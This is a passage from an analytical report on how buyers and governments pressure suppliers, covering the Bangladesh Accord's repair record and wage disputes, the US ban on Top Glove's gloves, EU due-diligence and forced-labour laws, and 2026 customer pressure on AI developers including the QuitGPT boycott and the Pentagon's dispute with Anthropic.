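| Faults fixed, spring 2017 | 75% | 75.2% |
| Factories behind schedule, spring 2017 | 94% | 35% |
| Faults fixed, March 2018 | 83% | – |

The Accord's percentages include repairs that owners had reported but engineers had not yet checked. By October 2016, engineers had verified repairs to just over half of the faults found under the Accord, and by March 2018 they had verified 74% (97,235 of 131,953).

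The number of finished factories understates progress, because a factory with one fault left out of a hundred counts as unfinished. Even so, three years is a long time to leave people working in buildings with known hazards. The two schemes blamed the delays on shortages of money, unwilling owners, and difficulty getting genuine fire doors, alarms and sprinkler parts. Electrical repairs went fastest and structural repairs, the kind that might have saved Rana Plaza, went slowest. In March 2018, 29% of structural faults were still awaiting repair.

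In December 2015 Bangladesh's commerce minister announced that the government would not let either scheme continue past 2018, because "Bangladesh is now a safe place". Four months later, only 26 factories had finished their repairs.

In 2017 the two schemes together covered 2,256 factories with 3.2 million workers. That was 63% of garment workers by the NYU centre's count of 5.1 million, or 80% if Anner's figure of about 4 million is right. Most of the factories left out were probably small subcontractors that the brands had not approved or did not know about.

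### How much the binding clause explains

The unions' power to go to arbitration was probably not the main cause of the Accord's repairs, because the Alliance, which gave unions no such power, did at least as well. In spring 2017 the two had fixed the same share of faults, and the Alliance had more factories with repairs finished and fewer behind schedule. The Alliance had also punished factories more often. It had suspended 145 factories after inspecting 744, while the Accord had expelled 60 after inspecting more than 1,600.

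The comparison is less damaging to the Accord than it looks. Many factories supplied members of both schemes, so a fire door that the Accord required could also count as a success for the Alliance. The schemes also collected their data differently, and a scheme with easier deadlines will have fewer factories behind schedule. The Alliance might not have existed without the Accord, since companies such as Gap and Walmart were under pressure to join the Accord when they founded the Alliance.

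Still, the results suggest that factory owners responded mainly to what the two schemes shared. Both used engineers to find faults, applied similar building standards, and threatened owners with losing many buyers at once. Boudreau's experiment at the Alliance's suppliers also found that brands acting together could improve safety without giving unions the power to sue.

James and colleagues reach a similar view by another route. They studied the Accord's published figures and interviewed 18 people, including brand representatives, union officials, safety professionals and two officials of the factory owners' association. They conclude that the Accord had a widespread effect on safety and give much of the credit to two features that earlier researchers had underrated:

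- **Money.** Locke and his co-authors had argued that policing factories works poorly. James and colleagues answer that most policing was underfunded, whereas the Accord could afford over 100 engineers.
- **Publication.** Because anyone could look up a factory's overdue repairs, unions and campaigners could complain about them, and the Accord hired more inspectors in response to concern over the delays.

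Several interviewees credited the binding contract, but some of them worked for the Accord or the unions, which had reason to favor it. Several brands and factory owners' officials declined to take part.

Anner gives the contract more weight. In the five years after Rana Plaza, building safety improved dramatically, while union rights and pay made little or no lasting progress. Brands had signed a binding agreement only on safety. He also found that the number of Accord factories in multi-purpose buildings, such as Rana Plaza, fell from 155 in 2014 to 79 in 2018, as production moved out of central Dhaka. But Anner compares safety with wages, not the Accord with the Alliance. Safety would probably have improved more than wages even under a voluntary scheme, because the disaster had drawn attention to it and a repair costs less than a permanent pay rise.

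The binding clause applied to brands, so its effects should be easiest to see in their behavior. It made two of them pay at least $2.3 million that they had not volunteered. It also committed the companies for five years, long after press coverage had faded, and repairs took about that long. When the term ended, many signed again, though the contract could not require it. The Alliance closed after five and a half years, while the Accord's successor is still running.

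None of this evidence measures how many lives the Accord has saved. James and colleagues point out that the only reliable test is whether fires and collapses become much rarer over time. The Worker Rights Consortium, which helps oversee the Accord as a witness signatory, believes the Accord has prevented hundreds and probably thousands of deaths. That estimate would depend on how many buildings would otherwise have failed, but it is not far-fetched, because a single collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza would have killed over a thousand people.

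### Who paid for the repairs

Factory owners complained that they bore the cost of safety while their buyers paid them less. An official of their association told James and colleagues that buyers who blamed the factories "should pay us a little more" but threatened to go somewhere cheaper instead.

The price figures support the owners. Anner found that the price American importers paid for Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by 13% in the years after Rana Plaza, and argues that neither cotton prices nor exchange rates explain the drop. In his survey, factories' average profit margin had fallen to 7.7% by 2016. At that margin, a factory with $2 million in annual sales makes about $154,000 a year in profit, so repairs costing $250,000 to $350,000 would use up about two years' profit.

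Article 22 was supposed to prevent this. By October 2016 factories and brands had agreed on 1,361 plans for financing repairs, but brands had reported giving financial help in only 55 of them. The LSE researchers interviewed 152 managers at factories supplying Accord or Alliance members, and none reported receiving loans or other help. One recalled buyers saying "it is your problem, not mine".

The Clean Clothes Campaign's Ineke Zeldenrust questioned that finding in a comment on the researchers' article. By October 2018, she wrote, only 127 factories had asked for financial help, and most of the 1,645 finance plans described the factory as self-financing. The unions and brands on the steering committee also believed that brands gave more help than they reported. Rachel Alexander, one of the researchers, replied that some owners had kept quiet to avoid damaging their relationships with buyers,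 and others found the loans too expensive or the paperwork too difficult.

Alexander's explanation fits what is known about bargaining in the industry. An owner who fears losing an order will sign a form saying that no help is needed, and the brand can then use it as proof that it has met its duty. Article 22 made this easier because it requires affordable terms but specifies no amount. The NYU centre concluded that neither scheme firmly obliged brands to pay for repairs.

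The factories made the repairs anyway, because they could not otherwise export to most large Western buyers. The Accord was therefore much better at making suppliers spend money than at making brands do so. Workers still benefited. In covered factories, 96% of the workers the LSE team interviewed felt safe at work, and 81% of the managers named safety as the industry's most important change since Rana Plaza. Some managers saw safety as a selling point.

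### From the Accord to the International Accord

The owners' resentment mattered politically. People whom James and colleagues interviewed estimated that half of Bangladesh's politicians had ties to the garment industry, mostly as owners, and said the government backed the Accord in public but the owners in private. When the first term ended in 2018, brands and unions signed a new three-year Accord, meant to hand the work to a competent national regulator. By late that year, 193 brands had signed, but Bangladesh's High Court was threatening to close the Accord's Dhaka office.

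The compromise was a new local body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, in which factory owners share control with brands and unions. It took over the inspections on 1 June 2020. The brands' obligations to the unions did not change, so the unions could still enforce them, but owners now had a say in the inspections of their own factories.

The 2018 contract expired on 31 August 2021, and the International Accord replaced it the next day. Under the new agreement, unions can still enforce the brands' promises, and brands must still pay adequate prices and drop factories that refuse to become safe. The signatories can also extend it to other countries. In November 2023 they agreed to a further three years, with automatic renewal for three more, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023). Automatic renewal means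 that brands no longer have to be persuaded to sign again every few years as the memory of Rana Plaza fades.

The Accord's first expansion was to Pakistan. The decision came in December 2022, more than ten years after locked exits trapped workers in the fire at Ali Enterprises in Karachi. Inspectors made pilot visits to seven Pakistani factories and found that none had adequate fire exits, according to The News International's *129 global brands and retailers have joined Pakistan Accord*. The Pakistani programme will run to the end of 2029, Just Style reports.

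The International Accord now has 300 signatory brands, more than any earlier version had. Together they buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ over 3.4 million workers.

In Bangladesh, the programme covered 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers on 30 September 2026. Inspectors had made 76,804 visits since 2013 and found 297,126 faults, and the average factory had completed 81% of its repairs. On the public list, completion ranges from 0% at one factory with 2,500 workers to 100% at several others.

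The 81% is an average across factories, while the 83% of March 2018 is a share of all faults, so the two are not directly comparable. Engineers have recorded about 165,000 more faults since March 2018, as factories joined, expanded or let old problems return, so the 81% does not mean that the same fifth of the repairs has been waiting since 2013. Because buildings need repeated inspection to stay safe, the work will probably never be finished in the way the first Accord's five-year term implied.

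The Accord cannot prevent every accident. On 20 September 2026, a gas cylinder exploded at Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, outside Dhaka, and started a fire. The International Accord expressed its condolences for the victims.

### Wages and the protests of November 2026

The Accord does not cover pay. It deals with working hours and union rights only where they affect safety, for example when a manager dismisses a union member for reporting a crack in the wall. Workers who felt safe still told the LSE researchers they were unhappy with low wages, compulsory overtime and abusive managers.

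The minimum wage rose sharply in the months after Rana Plaza, but by February 2018 its dollar value had fallen from $68 a month to $63.60. Anner calls this 6.47% drop a fall in real wages, but it reflects only the exchange rate, and rising prices in Bangladesh will have cut workers' buying power further. Unions had spread from fewer than 100 factories to 440, helped by foreign pressure to change the law, but the government then began rejecting more of their applications. In December 2016, after demonstrations in Ashulia, factories dismissed about 1,600 workers and police arrested 34 trade unionists.

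Ten years later the conflict was much larger. Workers wanted to raise the minimum wage from 12,500 taka a month to at least 30,000. On 2 November 2026, their protests and clashes with police led 679 factories to stop production, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment factories shut again as wage protests turn violent* (2026). Protesters blocked roads, set fire to a police vehicle and, according to factory owners, damaged 20 to 25 factories. The day before, the government had set up a six-member wage board with two members representing workers and two representing employers.

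The workers' side lowered its demand to 18,000 taka, and the owners raised their offer from 15,000 to 17,000, about $138 a month. ABC News' *Bangladesh raises minimum wage for garment workers after weeks of protests* (2026) reports that the board chose 17,000 by four votes to two at about two in the morning on 25 November. The Express Tribune's *Bangladesh raises minimum wage by 36%* (2026) reports that the rise was the smallest in percentage terms since the industry's first minimum wage in 1986, and that it followed rises of 56% in 2023, 51% in 2018 and 77% in 2013. Later on 25 November, workers blocked a highway in Gazipur, and police fired tear gas.

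The final gap between the two sides was 1,000 taka a month, worth about $8. If all 4 million garment workers had received it, the industry would have paid roughly $390 million more a year, or 1.4% of its $28.1 billion value in 2016. That is less than half the annual price rise that labour groups had thought would be enough for building repairs in 2013.

The brands had no seat on the wage board, but both sides were arguing partly about them. Babul Akhter, a union leader who represented workers on the board, told owners who could not afford decent wages to negotiate better prices with their buyers. Selim Raihan, an economist at the University of Dhaka, warned that a large wage rise could make Bangladesh less competitive, and also called for fairer prices from foreign buyers. *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers* (Lawler, 2026) reported on 5 November that the Clean Clothes Campaign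 had asked brands to support the workers. The brands could ignore this request without breaking a contract, unlike a request for a fire door.

Unions are trying to extend binding agreements from safety to wages. IndustriALL's *ACT Cambodia agreement and wage increases explained* (2026) describes legally binding commitments by brands that are meant to raise garment wages in Cambodia, where the minimum is $210 a month. Brands have less reason to sign these than they had to sign the Accord in May 2013. Higher wages cost them money every month, and low pay rarely produces a single event that puts their names on the front page. In October 2026 IndustriALL was still urging investors to press brands to join.

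## Import bans and due-diligence laws

Unions could enforce the Bangladesh Accord only against brands that had signed it, but governments can also bind companies that would never sign. A customs agency can stop a factory's goods at the port, and a legislature can make brands responsible for abuses at their suppliers. The evidence on import bans is better, because courts and regulators have made little use of the French and German due-diligence laws and the European Union's version does not apply until 2029.

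### Top Glove in Malaysia

In December 2018 The Guardian interviewed 16 migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh at Top Glove, the world's largest maker of rubber gloves. They described 12-hour days with one day off a month, and all 16 said the company was holding their passports against their will. The Bangladeshis had paid 18,000 to 20,000 ringgit in recruitment fees for jobs with a basic wage of 1,000 ringgit a month, and many started work owing a year and a half of basic pay. Top Glove admitted that overtime was excessive but called the allegations unfounded, and said it held passports only for safekeeping.

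UL, Bureau Veritas and SGS were among the firms that had audited or certified the factories, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion*. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (De Lacey, 2021) reports that 28 audits detected no signs of forced labour, but does not list the audits. One worker told The Guardian that before an auditor's visit, managers gave workers the keys to the lockers that held their passports and had them sign a form.

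A 1930 US law bans the import of goods made with forced labour. US Customs can hold a company's goods on reasonable evidence, and the company then has to show that it has fixed the problem. The main dates below come from the US Department of Labor's *Example in Action*, and the March 2021 finding comes from Free Malaysia Today's *US ‘finds’ evidence of Top Glove forced labour, goods banned* (2021).

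- 15 July 2020: Customs banned Top Glove's gloves.
- August 2020: Impactt, a British consultancy that Top Glove had hired, began quarterly checks.
- 29 March 2021: Customs announced "conclusive evidence" of forced labour, which let it seize gloves as well as hold them.
- April 2021: Impactt confirmed that Top Glove had repaid more than $36.3 million in recruitment fees to 12,676 current and former workers.
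- 9 September 2021: Customs lifted the ban.

The repayments took about nine months, and the ban lasted almost 14 months. Workers received about $2,900 each on average. The total was about 3% of Top Glove's 2018 sales, so the company could have afforded to repay them earlier.

Top Glove first responded to the ban by citing another audit. Six days after the ban began, it announced that one of its factories had earned an A rating in May under a scheme run by amfori, a business association, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Top Glove rebuffs forced-labour claims with social audit "A rating"*. But amfori told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it had concerns about the rating and that its scheme did not show that Top Glove's labour practices met international requirements.

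Impactt was also working for the company it was checking, as many social auditors do. According to the Department of Labor, Impactt found no remaining signs of forced labour among direct employees in January 2021, but Impactt (2021) refers to six that remained that month. Customs kept the ban in place in April and said that it independently verified whatever companies submitted, according to The Vibes' *Top Glove still not in the clear with US Customs*. Unlike a brand that needs gloves, Customs was not a customer with a reason to accept a favourable report.

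Customs eventually decided that Top Glove had dealt with every sign of forced labour the agency had identified. The labour activist Andy Hall (2021), in *Statement to be attributed to Andy Hall, international migrant worker rights specialist*, welcomed the end of the ban but wrote that the company had still not fully compensated tens of thousands of workers for past forced labour. That is several times the number of workers the company had repaid.

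### Why the ban had more force than a buyer's threat

The ban came when private buyers had unusually little leverage. Bhutta, Bostock and colleagues (2021), in *Forced Labour in the Malaysian Medical Gloves Supply Chain*, report that glove prices had roughly quadrupled in the pandemic and that manufacturers were increasingly dictating terms. A hospital that cancelled its order would have struggled to find gloves elsewhere, while Top Glove could easily have found another customer. But the United States buys about a third of the world's gloves, and the ban cut Top Glove off from all its American customers at once, so no importer could gain by continuing to buy after its competitors stopped.

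Britain relied on its purchasing contracts instead. The National Health Service (NHS) had applied a labour-standards system to its glove contracts since 2015, with paper assessments and a yearly factory audit. It was buying Top Glove's products when The Guardian published its findings, and the British government was still buying them in September 2020, two months after the American ban. As far as Bhutta and colleagues knew, none of the NHS suppliers involved had lost a contract or faced an investigation for breach. The comparison is useful because the British and American governments were dealing with the same factories, though the American market was much larger.

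Other glove makers changed too. The United States had banned gloves from WRP, another Malaysian company, in September 2019, and lifted that ban six months later after WRP made changes. Bhutta and colleagues surveyed 1,491 glove workers between August 2020 and April 2021 and found that a quarter had been repaid some of their fees. The researchers think the two bans encouraged repayment across the industry, but three of the researchers worked for Impactt, which had an interest in that conclusion, and the Malaysian government was also raiding dormitories at the time. Fees were the only sign of forced labour that improved during the pandemic. Overcrowding and overtime got worse, and 42% of the workers said they could not take leave without paying a deposit.

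Top Glove could easily repay its workers because of its profits during the boom, but a ban on a struggling factory might close it before the workers got anything. Bans also work best when the owner can end the abuse. That is harder in Xinjiang, the target of the American ban of 2022, because a factory owner can't solve the problem by repaying workers' fees where the Chinese government places people in jobs.

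### How a due-diligence law works

An import ban targets the goods, while a due-diligence law requires the brand to look for abuses among its suppliers, prevent or stop those it finds, and help repair the harm. If the brand fails to do so, a regulator may fine it, or a court may order it to change its practices or pay damages.

France passed the first broad law of this kind, the Duty of Vigilance Law, in 2017. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act took effect in 2023. The EU adopted its own version in 2024, and the current text is *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026). A directive sets out what member states' national laws must contain.

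| | France | Germany | EU directive, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | At least 1,000 employees in Germany (3,000 during 2023) | EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Who can sue | Unions and campaign groups can seek a court order; victims can seek damages | No new right to damages; unions and campaign groups can sue for victims under existing law | National law decides |
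| Maximum fine | None | €8 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover for larger companies | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Early enforcement | First full judgment in 2023: an order to improve a plan | No fines in 2023 | Does not apply until July 2029 |

The French law has no fines because France's Constitutional Council struck them down in 2017, so enforcement depends on someone going to court. In the first case to reach a full judgment, a postal union sued La Poste, the national postal company, over undocumented workers at its subcontractors. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste to assess its risks properly and improve its checks on subcontractors, but set no financial penalty for delay. An appeal court upheld the order in 2025. The union showed that a court can examine the quality of a company's plan, which no brand's code of conduct allows. But the order concerned only the plan, so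 La Poste could have complied without making any subcontracted worker better off.

A federal agency enforces Germany's due-diligence act, so enforcement does not depend on victims finding a lawyer. In September 2025 the cabinet backed a bill that would weaken the act by abolishing companies' reporting duty and limiting fines to serious breaches.

### The EU directive after the cuts

The EU directive includes several requirements that ordinary audits leave out. Where relevant, a company must change its own purchasing practices and help a small supplier pay for improvements that would otherwise threaten its survival. Anyone with good reason to suspect a breach can complain to the national regulator, which must assess the complaint. A company may suspend a supplier only as a last resort, after considering whether suspension would do more harm than staying.

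Member states and the European Parliament weakened the directive before it applied to anyone. In April 2025 they postponed it, and in February 2026 they adopted *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which raised the thresholds from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. The stated aims were to reduce the burden on business and to concentrate on the companies with the most influence over their suppliers. Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

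The amendment also capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, whereas the 2024 text had required a cap of at least 5%. For a company with €1.5 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is now €45 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the compliance inequality implies that this fine would deter only breaches that save the company less than €5 million. The regulator can also order the company to fix the problem, and the publicity might cost a famous brand more than the fine.

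The revision hurt victims more than its simplifications helped companies. It removed the 2024 text's EU-wide right to damages and the requirement that European courts apply that right even if another country's law would normally govern the case. Under the 2024 rules, the families who sued KiK over the Karachi fire might have avoided the Pakistani time limit that ended their case. The directive still guarantees claimants at least five years to sue, but that may not help them if a court applies the law of the country where the factory was.

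The cuts could also weaken the older national laws. The directive now explicitly allows member states to bring existing laws into line with it, including their scope, so Germany could exempt most of the companies its act covers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the changes a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a "landmark shift", because very large companies will have a legal duty that extends to their suppliers worldwide.

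### The EU ban on goods made with forced labour

A separate EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015* (2024), resembles the American ban. From 14 December 2027, nobody may sell products in the EU, or export them from it, if they were made with forced labour. Unlike the directive, the regulation applies to companies of every size (Heber, 2026, *Update on the EU Forced Labour Regulation*), so a small importer that the directive exempts could still lose a shipment.

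National authorities will investigate forced labour inside their own countries, and the European Commission will investigate it outside the EU. They can order companies to withdraw products made with it and recycle, donate or destroy them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *EU Forced Labor Ban Portal Is Open and the Clock Is Ticking*. But the authorities will generally have to prove forced labour before banning a product, whereas US Customs held Top Glove's gloves first and reached its formal finding eight months later, so European bans will probably be slower and rarer.

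The European Commission's preparations for the ban are running late. It opened an information portal and published guidelines on 30 June 2026, and the final guidelines appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 September, according to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026). A database of high-risk regions and products was due on 14 June but still missing in July, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026). The portal will not accept reports of forced labour until the ban takes effect.

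### Audits under the new laws

Supporters argue that these laws turn a campaign's demand into a duty on every competitor, so a brand that pays for safer factories no longer loses business to one that doesn't. The American glove bans support this argument, at least for recruitment fees. The directive supports it less well since the cuts, because a brand with 4,000 employees now has no duty under the directive but competes with companies that do.

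Critics expect companies to meet the new duties with the audits they already buy. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Beyond social auditing* reports that companies increasingly use social audits this way. When Britain bought gloves during the pandemic, for example, new suppliers had a contractual duty to check for modern slavery, but procurement staff told Bhutta and colleagues that the checks consisted of reading the factories' existing audits or companies' own statements. Partners for Dignity & Rights sees a "grave danger" that new regulations will entrench social auditing, an industry worth more than $300 million by its own estimate.

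The directive leaves room for this. Companies may use outside auditors to check suppliers, and their first search for risks relies only on reasonably available information, which usually rules out questioning suppliers. A company that takes appropriate measures but misses an abuse has not broken the law. In 2019, a buyer of Top Glove's products could have cited many clean audits, but a regulator might ask why it had not read The Guardian's reporting on the company.

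Under the directive, auditors must be fully independent, and hiring one does not protect a company from liability. Auditors themselves have faced little legal risk, as the failed claims over Rana Plaza and the Karachi fire showed. De Lacey argues that the French law could change this, because it makes large French auditing firms liable for harm they cause. *Chasing the next shiny thing* warns that due diligence itself may prove a distraction unless workers help design it and can obtain compensation.

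Audits can be useful to a government that reads them closely. In 2019, auditors listed 61 violations at three sites of Brightway, another Malaysian glove maker, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Inside Retail Asia. All 78 workers they interviewed had paid recruitment fees of up to $4,200. Yet the auditors stated in each report's summary that there was no forced labour. Malaysian officials raided the sites in December 2020 and reported finding workers living in shipping containers, which Brightway denied. Hall then drew US Customs' attention to the details in the audits, and Customs opened an investigation. After the raid, Brightway repaid 38 million ringgit, about $9.2 million, to its 2,719 workers. The auditors had recorded the fees 19 months before the raid, but Brightway's customers had not made the company repay them.

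## What AI customers have done so far

Customers put pressure on two AI developers in 2026, and both cases began with the same dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded a $200 million contract to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic refused. Hours after the talks failed, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network.

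Some ChatGPT users responded by boycotting OpenAI, while the Pentagon set out to remove Anthropic from its supply chain.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT, an online campaign, accused OpenAI of agreeing to let the Pentagon use its models for "killer robots and mass surveillance". It urged people to switch to other chatbots, including Claude and Google's Gemini (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed the accusation, saying that the company's contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

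The boycott's size looks very different in the organisers' counts and in the measured app data. The app data below come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, as reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuitGPT | Early March | Cancellations, shared posts and sign-ups | More than 1.5 million |
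| QuitGPT | June | Pledges to cancel | 700,000 |
| Sensor Tower | 28 February | US uninstalls, against the day before | Up 295% |
| Sensor Tower | 28 February to 3 March | Average daily uninstalls, against the previous 30 days | Up 200% |
| Sensor Tower | Early March | US daily users, against a week earlier | Down 2% |

QuitGPT's June figure is lower than its March figure because it covers only pledges, so the boycott did not necessarily shrink. Neither figure measures how many people stopped paying. The 1.5 million included people who shared a post, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and some who pledged to cancel may not have done so.

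The 295% rise means nearly four times as many Americans deleted the app on that Saturday as on the Friday. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even a rise this large can involve a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 normally does, three times that rate for four days would remove about 1.2% of users, which fits the small fall in daily use. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. Lee reports a larger fall, of 17%, in US visits to ChatGPT's website, but appears to compare a Sunday with the previous Monday, when more people are at work.

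Claude's gains were large relative to its size. It reached first place in Apple's American App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had already been climbing before the dispute, from 124th place in late January, helped by Super Bowl advertisements.

### What OpenAI changed

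By Monday 2 March, two days after the jump in uninstalls, Altman had gone back to the Pentagon to rework the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes three changes:

- The new wording barred intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- It covered personal data that the Pentagon buys, such as location records and browsing histories. The earlier text had mentioned only "private information".
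- Altman said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use the service unless the two sides modified the contract again.

The parties had agreed on the surveillance wording but had not yet signed it. The word "intentional" may allow surveillance that the Pentagon considers incidental. None of the three changes concerned autonomous weapons.

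The backlash almost certainly caused the revision. Altman told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026). But the backlash included critics who questioned the contract's civil liberties protections as well as users who deleted the app, and Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X. It is impossible to say how much the boycott added. The revision changed what one customer could do with OpenAI's models, but there is no sign that it changed how OpenAI trained or tested them.

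ChatGPT's later growth suggests that the boycott had little lasting effect on its overall use. By June it had become the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). In the same month its market share fell below 50% for the first time (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). Both can happen if the market grows faster than ChatGPT. Some of the new users were going to Gemini, which QuitGPT had recommended, so the boycott may have contributed a little to the shift, but ordinary competition from Google is a simpler explanation.

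Revenue would be a better test, since a boycott costs OpenAI little if the people who leave were using the free version. Makwana (2026), in *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?*, a July opinion piece in the advertising trade press, mentions a drop in paid subscriptions. But the piece appeared more than four months after the Pentagon deal, and no public revenue figure separates the effect of the boycott from that of competition.

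QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the campaign's complaints had by then widened to OpenAI's power and ambitions in general. The count of 700,000 pledges comes from Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), which reports it alongside a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a political committee that supports President Trump. Some people probably pledged because of the donation, so even an accurate count of cancellations would overstate how many users left over AI safety.

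### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else. The Pentagon did that, but it also tried to punish Anthropic.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 3 March, after Anthropic refused, he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Semafor notes that the government usually reserves the label for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business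 with Anthropic.

Hegseth's order to contractors matters most for the comparison with factories, because he tried to stop other customers from buying as well, whereas a brand that leaves a supplier withdraws only its own business.

Anthropic has given two different impressions of how much the designation hurt its business. On 5 March its chief executive told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). By September the company was saying that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It had reason to reassure customers in March and to stress the damage once it was in court, so the true cost is uncertain.

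Anthropic sued in March. The case is confusing because Hegseth had designated the company under two separate laws, and different courts reviewed them.

- March: Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the Pentagon from labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and blocked Trump's order to federal agencies.
- 27 August: Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She also struck down Hegseth's order to contractors.
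- 3 September: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".
- 25 September: a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Michael seemed to be defying Lin, but lawyers told FedScoop that he was probably referring to the second designation, which Lin had not reviewed. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) adds that part of his statement was still hard to explain, because he said the label also applied to the defence industry, and Lin had just thrown out the designation under the law that protects that industry.

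The two courts disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk, and that the government was using Anthropic's Mythos model. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. Its majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

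The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law more narrowly, as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data through it, but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

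### Pressure to loosen safeguards

A large customer can press a developer to loosen its safeguards as well as tighten them. The Pentagon, for example, demanded fewer restrictions, whereas campaigners hope that customers will demand more.

The Pentagon's objections also went beyond the contract. Michael complained on television about a company with a "different policy preference that is baked into the model", referring to the constitution, which Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the complaint and calls it senseless, since the military was still using Claude. The Pentagon has a better case than Gizmodo allows, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. But a customer who objects to how a developer trained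 its model is asking for influence over the model itself, which other customers may use too.

In June a presidential memo went further and required AI vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A developer that found a dangerous fault in such a model might therefore need permission to fix it.

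Anthropic has kept its two limits despite the pressure, but the Pentagon got most of what it wanted by changing suppliers. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. That would slightly miss the 180-day deadline of 2 September, but it was still quick for software that analysts had expected to be painful to replace. A developer that refuses a large customer can lose the work to a rival that accepts, much as a garment factory can lose an order to a cheaper one.

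Other developers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting the company, told FedScoop that businesses might avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next target. But government agencies have different needs, and they don't necessarily follow the one most hostile to a developer. Parts of the same government kept buying from Anthropic. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it.

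### What business customers asked for

Large companies have bargained mainly over commercial terms. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* describes big customers renegotiating annual contracts with AI developers. Software companies traditionally use renewals to persuade customers to commit to spending more, but some of these customers were resisting.

Businesses also commonly want limits on how long a developer keeps the text they send to a model. A bank that asks for immediate deletion is protecting its clients' records and its own secrets. This is a kind of safety, but it doesn't protect other people from someone who uses the same model to harm them.

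No business customer is publicly known to have made public safety a condition of purchase in 2026. A customer might, for instance, refuse to buy a model until outside testers had checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Most contracts are confidential, so a few may contain such terms. But a company that had won such a promise would have good reason to advertise it, as would campaigners.

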